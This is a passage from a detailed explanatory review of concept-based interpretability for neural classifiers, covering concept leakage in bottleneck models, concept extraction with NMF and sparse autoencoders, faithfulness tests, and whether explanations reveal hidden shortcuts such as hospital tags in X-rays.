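where I(ĉ_i; y) is what the predicted value reveals about the class, I(c_i; y) is what the true concept reveals, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. With equal numbers of goldfinches and crows, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept "black wings" reveals 0 bits, since both species have them, but the values 0.9 and 0.6 reveal the whole bit. The leakage score is 1, its maximum. A second score measures how much each concept's value reveals about the other concepts.

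Across eight datasets, the correlation between a model's average CTL score and the harm done by full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a related measure, the information that the graded values add about the class once the yes-or-no values are known. In the goldfinch example, this measure is also 1 bit.

### What it costs to stop it

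The obvious remedy for leakage is to pass only yes-or-no concept values to f and to train f on the true concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers accuracy, because the two parts of the model can't adapt to each other. Even with yes-or-no values, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless concepts could capture a surprising amount about a digit. In their tests, neither adding spare, unlabelled values to absorb the extra information nor forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated stopped the leakage.

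*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards g for encoding the concept in each value but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. The paper adds a penalty for any part of a value that the true concept can't predict. In the example, this penalty would push 0.9 and 0.6 closer together, because the true concept is "yes" in both cases.

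At its strictest setting, the penalty reduced accuracy on birds from 77.6% to 73.5%. On a task where the model had to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that we shouldn't count this as a loss, and that seems right for the shapes, because nearly all of the 99.9% had come from information that the explanation left out. On another set of shapes, the mildest penalty removed most of the leakage and accuracy stayed at 100%.

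Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects to the goal of removing leakage. People rarely have a complete list of concepts, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with very little leakage got 47.6% of species right. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled values got 73.3% right and predicted the concepts about equally well.

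Such a side channel often makes corrections useless, because f can predict the class without using the concepts. To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga writes the true concepts into the bottleneck during training and penalises any class errors that remain. Corrections then worked well. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted values for each species matched those in the model with little leakage, compared with 2.0 without the extra penalty.

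This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its concepts sensibly, but it doesn't show that the concepts account for its decisions. The accuracy figures imply that the leaky model was right and the other wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, and for many of those birds the unlabelled values presumably determined the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain the class either. That is fair if the user knows the explanation is partial, but a list of 22 bird concepts with no mention of the other 500 values would be misleading.

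### Are wing concepts predicted from wings?

A model can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues drew heat maps for individual bird concepts. In both joint and independent models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They warn that heat maps may be poorly suited to showing what a concept prediction relies on, and the watermark experiments with cats and dogs give some support to that warning.

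Other tests don't depend on such maps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), researchers covered parts of the input and found that hiding the part a concept refers to had much the same effect as hiding an unrelated part. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which used the same bird photographs, checked whether each concept's strongest activation fell near the right part of the body. It did so more often when the training labels described the individual photograph instead of the species. Even so, activations for tails and legs fell near the right part less than 9% of the time, perhaps because these parts are small and the grid of activations is coarse.

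The majority vote probably explains much of this. If every crow has the label "black wings", a network can correctly predict that label by recognising a crow from its beak, even when the wings are out of sight. It then infers the concept from the species, the reverse of what a bottleneck is meant to do. *SL-CBM* (2026) goes beyond better labels by training the model to tie each concept to the relevant region of the picture.

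The concepts offer some protection against irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of place in training and shuffling the places for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time, and the joint bottleneck model 48%. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against several backgrounds and the background predicts it less reliably. But 48% is still high, and the joint bottleneck models got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly twice as many as on the original photographs.

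### Concepts without hand labelling

Labelling 112 concepts by hand is expensive, so later methods get the concepts and labels from other models. A language model can list properties that distinguish the classes, and CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, can then score how well each property matches each picture. Another method uses an object detector to check whether each concept appears in the picture.

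Most of these methods are post hoc. They keep the body of an existing classifier fixed, fit a small concept predictor to its internal features, and train a new class predictor on top. The result is a new classifier that shares the old one's features. Like any surrogate, it explains the old classifier's decisions only to the extent that it behaves the same way.

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out that language models often suggest concepts nobody can see in a picture, such as the taste of a food. Their method instead uses a sparse autoencoder to extract recurring patterns from CLIP's features, and a second model names the patterns. Across 11 image datasets, their classifier averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same features and 85.7% for an earlier method that used a language model's concepts.

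However, accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random combinations of a classifier's features. Accuracy was nearly as high as with the same number of real concepts. A classifier with two features, a₁ and a₂, illustrates why. If its two meaningless "concepts" are a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, half their sum is a₁ and half their difference is a₂, so the new class predictor can recover the original features and classify as before.

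### Labels that may be wrong, but not in the wrong way

Schmalwasser and colleagues also worked out when borrowed labels produce faithful concepts, meaning ones that match the true concepts on the task's own pictures as well as the features allow. The labels can contain errors, provided that for every concept k and every feature a_j,

E[(c̃_k(x) − c_k(x)) · a_j(x)] = 0

where c̃_k is the borrowed label, c_k is the true one and E is the average over pictures. In words, the errors must not be systematically related to the features that the classifier has learned. If this holds, the concept predictor that fits the borrowed labels best is also the one that fits the true labels best.

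Suppose there are ten pictures of lakes, four of them with boats, and ten of fields. One of the classifier's features is 1 for water and 0 otherwise. A labelling model that marks a boat wherever there is water makes six errors of +1, all in pictures where the feature is 1. The average of error times feature is 6/20 = 0.3, and the concept predictor learns to label water as "boat". A different model also makes six errors, but it misses three of the boats and marks three that aren't there in other lake pictures. These errors cancel, so the average is 0.

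The researchers tested this on artificial pictures of single objects, where they knew every shape, colour and texture. The last column below shows the results of applying the correct rule for turning concepts into classes to the predicted concepts, instead of using a class predictor trained to classify as accurately as possible from them.

| Source of concept labels | Concepts right | Classes right, trained predictor | Classes right, correct rule |
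|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels, but for unrelated pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The labelling models' errors did a great deal of harm, even though random errors in a quarter of the labels did almost none. The trained predictor's accuracy did not show this difference. Grounding DINO's 85% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the model rarely detected the concepts, and "absent" is usually the right answer when each object has only a few of them.

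The last row concerns a different danger, that a concept predictor trained on other pictures may fail on the task's pictures even if every label was correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart, because concepts transferred worse when the sets were easier to tell apart. This check needs no concept labels for the task.

Their check for systematic errors is harder to use because it requires true labels for at least a sample of pictures. The correlation is also not enough by itself. The size of the errors matters too, since the average correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO, whose concepts did worst with the correct rule. Drawings of plain shapes are unlike the photographs these labelling models learned from, so the table may exaggerate how badly the models do on birds.

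### The decision or only its last step?

Even without leakage, a bottleneck explains only how the model got from concepts to a class. A deep network as opaque as any other predicts the concepts from pixels. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls such models transparent "at least to some extent". SpamAssassin's report is similar, in that the sum is exact but the largest item comes from a learned classifier.

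For knee X-rays, most of the mistakes also arise in the unexplained step, predicting the concepts from the image. Margeloiu and colleagues found a typical error of 0.16 when the class predictor received all ten true concepts, and 0.44 when it received an independent model's predictions. If a patient gets the wrong grade, the model has probably predicted a concept incorrectly from the X-ray. The list of concepts can show which one is wrong, but not why.

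A radiologist can check an X-ray for a bone spur without knowing how the network found one. A grade alone can't be checked that way. The check is only as reliable as the match between the network's number for a concept and the concept's name, which depends on how engineers train the model. Independent training prevents the class predictor from learning to use extra information hidden in those numbers. On knees, the independently trained model was as accurate as an ordinary network, probably because doctors define the grade by the same ten signs. On birds, it misidentified 24.0% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. A developer who wants to close that gap has to let the model use information that the concepts don't name.

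## An object classifier: concepts found without labels

TCAV and concept bottleneck models both start from a list of concepts that somebody wrote down. Other methods start from the network's activations and look for patterns that recur across many pictures. People or other models then try to name these patterns.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation). ACE takes pictures of one class and cuts each picture up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches. The large patches tend to capture whole objects and the small ones textures. ACE enlarges every patch to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. It then clusters patches with similar activations, discards any far from the centre of their cluster, and computes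 a TCAV score for each cluster.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception v3, using 50 pictures for each of 100 classes. For police vans, the important clusters included tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van didn't matter. For "basketball", the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys, not the ball. They then checked 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

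They also pasted patches from a class's four most important clusters onto a blank picture in random positions. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly. The patches are therefore enough for those classes, although the network may also use an object's overall shape in normal photographs.

A stretched patch of tyre is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the activations it produces may be misleading. ACE also can't isolate a concept that doesn't occupy its own patch of the image, such as sepia tone.

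### Splitting activations into parts

Clustering puts each patch in exactly one group. Suppose a layer has three neurons, wheels produce activations of (2, 0, 1), and police logos produce (0, 1, 1). A patch showing both might produce (2, 1, 2), the sum of the two, but clustering has to group it with either the wheels or the logos.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe ACE and its successors as solutions to a single problem. Given the activations a for a picture or patch, the aim is to find concept directions v₁ to v_k and amounts u₁ to u_k such that

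a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_kv_k

The directions are the same for every picture, but the amounts differ. Clustering sets one amount to 1 and the rest to 0. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data, requires perpendicular directions but allows negative amounts, so it might describe a patch as containing minus half a wheel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in the directions and the amounts to be zero or more, so concepts can only add to one another, as the wheel and the logo do.

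Two later methods, ICE and CRAFT, use NMF. ICE factorises the activations at each position in the picture, which shows where a concept occurs, and measures the concept's importance with TCAV. CRAFT factorises activations averaged over all positions, and measures a concept's importance by how much of the variation in the class score it accounts for.

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and clustering on the last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The error in rebuilding the activations, relative to their size, was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering. But PCA's directions changed much more than those of the other methods when the researchers extracted them from different sets of pictures. The researchers prefer NMF as a compromise between low error and stability. All three errors are large, so each method's list of concepts leaves out a good deal of what the network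 computes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of unit values z, and its decoder turns z back into a copy of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of learned weights and the b's are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction, so the decoder adds up directions in the amounts given by z, much as NMF does. Training minimises the average of this loss over many inputs:

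‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the unit values, so λ sets the penalty for using units. A common variant, the Top-K autoencoder, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest unit values.

An autoencoder usually has many more units than the layer has neurons, because researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. A network could do this by giving each concept its own direction and rarely using many of these directions at once. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). An encoder that uses the same three directions computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, and the decoder returns (2, 0), an exact copy. If the first two concepts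 are both present with strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73). The encoder computes 1 and 1 for them instead of 2 and 2, so the copy is half the size it should be.

An autoencoder can copy activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using invented activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these lists. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the Top-K type found 43%.

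### Adding the concepts back up

With a real classifier nobody knows the true directions, but it is still possible to check whether the extracted concepts account for its scores. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, did this for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes of Caltech-101, a standard collection of photographs. Each explanation consisted of five concepts per class, with a stated importance for each. For every photograph, they multiplied the amount of each concept by its importance and added up the results:

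rebuilt score for class i = Σ_k α_ik u_ik

Here u_ik is the amount of class i's concept k in the photograph, and α_ik is that concept's importance. If the explanation is faithful, the rebuilt scores should match the classifier's.

To check the test, Kumar and Ahuja needed an explanation they knew to be perfect. The network's last layer is a weighted sum, so they treated each class's weights as a vector, using its direction as the class's only concept and its length as the importance. They then made two worse explanations, one with random importances and one with random importances and directions.

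ICE's measure of faithfulness gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances. It uses the concepts to rebuild the activations and then runs the classifier's last layer on them, so the importances don't affect the score. The measure published with ConceptSHAP, another extraction method, trains an extra network of about a million adjustable numbers to rebuild the activations. In one version of that measure, the perfect explanation matched the classifier's top choice 9% of the time and the completely random one matched it 98% of the time. With simple addition, the perfect explanation had no error and the other two had large errors.

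The main error concerns probabilities. A classifier of this kind converts its scores into a probability for each class, and the test converts the rebuilt scores in the same way. For each photograph,

error = ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

where p_i is the classifier's probability for class i and p̂_i is the rebuilt one. Suppose the classifier gives 0.7 to "piano", 0.2 to "chair" and 0.1 to "lamp", and the rebuilt probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and half their sum is 0.3. That is how much probability has ended up on the wrong classes. An error of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. "Piano" is the top choice in both cases, so a test of top choices alone would find nothing wrong.

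| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top choice | Error over class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained to preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | NMF | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | NMF | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | Several directions per concept | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, but from segments of pictures | 99.7% | 0.384 |
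| Sparse autoencoder | Top-K, with 505 units | 99.2% | 0.195 |

The autoencoder did best, but it misplaced about a fifth of the probability on average. ICE agreed with the classifier's top choice almost every time but misplaced 63% of the probability. This agreement is weak evidence that ICE's importances are meaningful, because the explanation with perfect directions and random importances agreed 97.5% of the time.

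Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most of the methods do badly because they find each class's concepts from pictures of that class alone. These methods then have to use concepts extracted from pictures of pianos to explain why a photograph of a chair gets a low "piano" score. The autoencoder learns from all the classes together.

Some of ICE's error may also come from how the test uses its importances. These are TCAV scores, proportions between 0 and 1 that weren't designed as multipliers. An explanation that halved every score but was otherwise correct could do badly on this test. For example, if a classifier gives one class a score of 6 and the other 100 classes a score of 0, the top class has a probability of 0.80. Halving its score lowers that to 0.17, an error of 0.63. MCD had an advantage because Kumar and Ahuja calculated its importances from the classifier's own weights.

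But scale can't be ICE's only problem. Halving every score wouldn't change how the classes are ranked, yet the ranking from ICE's rebuilt scores had a correlation of just 0.09 with the classifier's. A user who sees five concepts and their importances also has no obvious way to combine them other than multiplying and adding.

The autoencoder's lead depends on the network. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* repeats the test on VGG11, an older design. The autoencoder again had the lowest error, but that error was 0.567, and the autoencoder matched the classifier's top choice only 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE. Adding more concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains soon levelled off.

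The test applies only to the network's final layer, because that is the only place where the score is a weighted sum of the activations. Nearly all the work of recognising a piano happens in earlier layers, and even a perfect result would not explain it. The test also doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. The perfect explanation in the test is the classifier's own table of weights, from which a person could learn little more than that an image is classified as a piano because it scores highly for piano.

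### Swapping concepts between faces

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, studied a detector that classifies pictures of faces as real or fake, and extracted 16 concepts from one of its later layers. Their method splits a picture's activations into a base, in which every concept is neutral, and an amount of each concept. To test the concepts, they combined one picture's base with a second picture's concept amounts and ran the rest of the detector on the result. The decision matched the detector's decision for the second picture 87.34% of the time.

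This is a more direct test than looking at examples, because it changes the activations and observes the decision. But the 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 78% of the pictures were fakes. If the researchers drew pairs at random and the detector was mostly right, always answering "fake" would match the second picture about 78% of the time. They don't report this comparison. They also chose the number of concepts partly by how well the swaps worked.

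In a second test, they added or removed concepts in pictures that the detector had got wrong, which corrected 99.8% of the decisions. This shows that the concepts can control the decision, but not that they caused the original mistakes, since a large enough change in a suitable direction can reverse almost any decision between two classes.

The concepts also describe some fakes much better than others. One that the researchers call "real nose" appears in 92% of the real test pictures and 5% of those made with a face-swapping method called DeepFakes. But it also appears in 84% of fakes made with another method, NeuralTextures, and "fake nose" appears in only 3% of them. If the detector catches those fakes, it must use finer differences in the amounts, or something outside the 16 concepts.

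### What to call them

ACE returns a group of patches, NMF returns a direction, and an autoencoder returns a numbered unit, all without names. To name a concept, someone has to look at the examples and decide what they have in common, and that person can be wrong even if the extraction worked perfectly.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with 30 people. When shown five patches from one cluster and one from elsewhere, participants picked out the odd one 99% of the time, slightly more often than with concepts that people had labelled by hand. Naming the clusters was harder. When participants described a cluster in one word, an average of 56% gave the most popular word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These labels imply different behaviour, since a classifier that relies on seeing a face should fail on a person seen from behind.

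Vanian and colleagues named each concept by checking which part of the face it overlapped, how it affected the decision, and what its five strongest examples looked like. They called one "fake forehead", but by their own measurements it overlaps hair far more than skin, occurs in nearly every picture, real or fake, and has a negligible effect on the decision. An investigator who read "fake forehead" in a report on a disputed video would probably draw the wrong conclusion. Another concept occurred in none of the pictures, so they couldn't name it, yet its sensitivity score for "real" was 0.98, one of the highest.

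Autoencoders can have tens of thousands of units, so researchers often use a language model to name them. Korznikov and colleagues describe the usual procedure for autoencoders trained on text. One model writes a short description for a unit based on up to 15 passages that strongly activate it. Another uses that description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the unit, half of which do. The unit's score is the proportion of correct predictions.

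A description that is much too broad can score well on this test. Suppose a unit responds only to the word "dosage" and is described as "medical text". All 50 passages that activate the unit will probably be medical, and few of the 50 random ones will be, so nearly all the guesses will be correct. The score would fall only if the test included medical passages without the word "dosage".

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the test on autoencoders that they had prevented from learning normally. In one version, the decoder's directions started at random and could never turn more than about 37 degrees from where they began. Its units scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined what activated each unit. About 30% of those units still scored above 0.7, while guessing would score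 0.5.

The first result is less damaging than it may seem, because a 37-degree turn can change a direction substantially. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but turning one by 37 degrees can raise its cosine similarity with a meaningful concept from 0 to 0.6. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one type of autoencoder reproduced 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training. Training therefore has an effect, but the naming score barely reflects it. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

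### Checking the names against people's labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared units with labels that people had already attached to photographs, instead of using written descriptions. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, another image model. For each labelled property, such as a striped belly on a bird, they looked for units that switched on in the photographs with that label.

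They allowed up to three units per property, because autoencoders often split a concept among several. Suppose 20 of 100 birds have striped bellies. One unit is on for ten of the striped birds and no others. A second is on for eight more striped birds and two without stripes. The first unit has an F1 score, a standard measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, of 0.67. Together the two score 0.9. In the real data, groups of units also matched people's labels better than single units did, but even the groups did considerably worse than simple classifiers trained on the labels. Much of what the image models represent about these properties therefore didn't appear as separate units.

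A unit can match a label for the wrong reason, for example by responding to the habitat where striped birds live. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one property of a bird, such as turning a plain belly striped, and kept the edits that passed an automatic check and a manual inspection. If the names are right, the "striped belly" units should switch on after that edit and the "plain belly" units should switch off.

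The two tests sometimes disagreed. Units in Top-K autoencoders matched the bird labels better as the autoencoders grew, up to 2,048 units, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger autoencoder has more units, so there is more chance that one happens to coincide with a label. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on the edits, so this test distinguishes trained autoencoders from untrained ones, which the naming score hardly did. But CLIP and DINOv2 weren't classifying anything here, so the study shows how well units match human concepts, not whether any decision depends on them.

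### Looking for harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use autoencoder units to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared two kinds of simple classifier, both trained on the chatbot's activations. One, a linear probe, could use all the activations, while the other could use only one or a few autoencoder units. The researchers expected the second kind to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier with fewer inputs has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

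The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new collections of requests and on harmful requests disguised in ways that weren't in its training data. Classifiers with a single unit couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 units, they did well on familiar kinds of request but noticeably worse on new ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, citing this and several other disappointing results.

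Marks, who has used autoencoders in other research, replied that the experiment tests a different idea. Even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than one that used everything. Another reader suggested that the chatbot might have its own notion of harm, slightly different from the human one. An autoencoder that found this notion would score worse against human labels even though it described the chatbot correctly. Predicting whether the chatbot will refuse a request would be a fairer test.

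These are good objections if the goal is to explain a model, since an explanation should describe the model's concepts, not ours. However, they don't account for the information missing from the autoencoder's copy. A member of the DeepMind team also replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests the autoencoders hadn't found the right concepts.

Marks sees more promise in letting people edit a classifier's concepts. Marks and others had earlier studied a classifier that used gender as a shortcut when classifying biographies. They looked through its units and removed those related to gender, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive.

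Simple alternatives have matched autoencoders elsewhere. Autoencoder units helped the DeepMind team notice that the harmful and harmless requests in their training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could have learned those differences instead of harm. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that autoencoders repeatedly showed promising results, but the advantage disappeared once they had built a strong enough alternative for comparison.

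## Hospital tags in hand X-rays: can explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

Ordinary testing couldn't reveal that the classifier relied on the copyright tag in the horse photographs, because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as a common problem. If the test data also contain the shortcut, a classifier that relies on it still achieves high accuracy. Explanations might reveal such a shortcut, but some of the best-known demonstrations, such as the husky study, come from researchers who already knew what the classifier was using.

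In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone detect a shortcut they don't already know about. They imagine an engineer who must check a knee arthritis classifier before a hospital starts using it. The classifier relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, but nobody has told her to look for one.

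### Planting the tag

The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming ten breeds of dog. They altered the training pictures of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who hadn't reached puberty.

A classifier doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because the training data contain one. To check, the researchers took pictures without the signal that the classifier had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured

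spurious score = P(decision becomes the planted class | signal added, earlier decision was another class)

They kept classifiers that scored above 0.85 as shortcut classifiers, and those that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class as normal ones. Adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older children would make a shortcut classifier label more than 170 of them "pre-puberty", and a normal one fewer than 20. Shortcuts this strong should be easier to detect than one that affects only an occasional decision.

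The experiment covered four kinds of heat map: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture. It also covered TCAV, which tests a concept the user names, and influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on a decision.

For someone who knows about the tag, a good heat map of a tagged picture should match an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Someone who doesn't know about it would have no reason to suspect a shortcut if the shortcut classifier's maps looked like the normal classifier's, so the researchers compared the two classifiers' maps of untagged pictures. To measure false alarms, they ran the normal classifier on tagged pictures and checked whether its maps resembled the shortcut classifier's maps or the ideal map.

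The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Each number measures how similar two maps look, and identical maps score 1. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Tag classifier's map and ideal map | Normal classifier's map and ideal map | Both classifiers' maps, tagged pictures | Both classifiers' maps, untagged pictures | Blur classifier's map and ideal map |
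|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The first column is less encouraging when compared with the second, because maps of the normal classifier also pointed to the tag, only somewhat less. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for the tag classifier and 0.76 for the normal one, so the map pointed to the tag slightly more when the classifier didn't rely on it. This agrees with the 2026 watermark experiments on cats and dogs. The heat maps did badly on blur even for someone who knew about it, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks.

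Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a shortcut to someone who sees only untagged pictures. Their numbers don't show this very clearly. Except with guided backpropagation, the two classifiers' maps of untagged hand X-rays were only weakly similar. But the maps of two normal classifiers trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and it is hard to interpret 0.37 without knowing how similar those maps would be. The engineer also has only one classifier, so she has nothing to compare its maps with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

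TCAV did better on false alarms. When the researchers tested "tag" or "stripe" as a concept, it distinguished the shortcut classifier from the normal one and didn't wrongly implicate the normal one. This was better than in the skin-lesion experiment, where TCAV scores stayed high for a microscope lens that the network had never seen in training. But TCAV failed on blur. When the researchers tested only concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, they found no significant difference between the classifiers for any of the signals. That doesn't prove the scores were the same, but it gives the engineer no evidence to act on.

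Methods that find concepts automatically, such as ACE, can miss the shortcut. ACE begins by cutting pictures into patches, and the researchers found that this step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Telling people what to look for

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge the dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group heard in advance about possible shortcuts and the other didn't. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings.

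| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Shortcut classifier, not warned | Shortcut classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned and were given TCAV tended to reject the shortcut classifier, and the researchers report that this worked only for visible signals. Perhaps TCAV helped because it names the cue.

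The researchers conclude that no method was effective for people without a warning. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the classifier, but it slightly understates the results. Unwarned participants gave the shortcut classifier a 4 without explanations and a 3 with any of the explanations, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. A developer whose rating drops from 4 to 3 might check the classifier again. With influence functions, however, participants also gave the normal classifier a 3, so some of their doubt may have been unrelated to the shortcut.

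### What a program can see in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They made up one set of perfect heat maps and one of pure noise, then scored both with the measure for a known signal. The perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so someone who saw only the noise's score would think those maps were excellent. The measures also use different units for heat maps and concepts, so they can't show which type of explanation is better.

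Their alternative replaces the human judge with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the program on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The score is the program's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 classifiers, where guessing gives 0.5. The pictures showed simple shapes, some flat and some three-dimensional, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture.

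| Explanation | Flat: square | Flat: stripe | Flat: noise | 3D: square | 3D: stripe | 3D: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score is better than guessing. Most surprisingly, the program identified the shortcut classifiers at least 98% of the time from heat maps of 3D pictures that didn't contain the signal and came from classes the signal had never marked. People could see nothing odd in those heat maps.

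Cardozo and colleagues take this as evidence that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But the program had learned from 70 classifiers with exactly that shortcut. To build such a program, an engineer would have to plant the hospital tag herself, so she would already have to know about it. A stricter test would train the program on classifiers that use the square and test it on classifiers that use the stripe. The result does show that the maps contain information about the shortcut, which is compatible with the user study because both papers find that people struggle to see that information.

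### Do surrogates help people predict a classifier?

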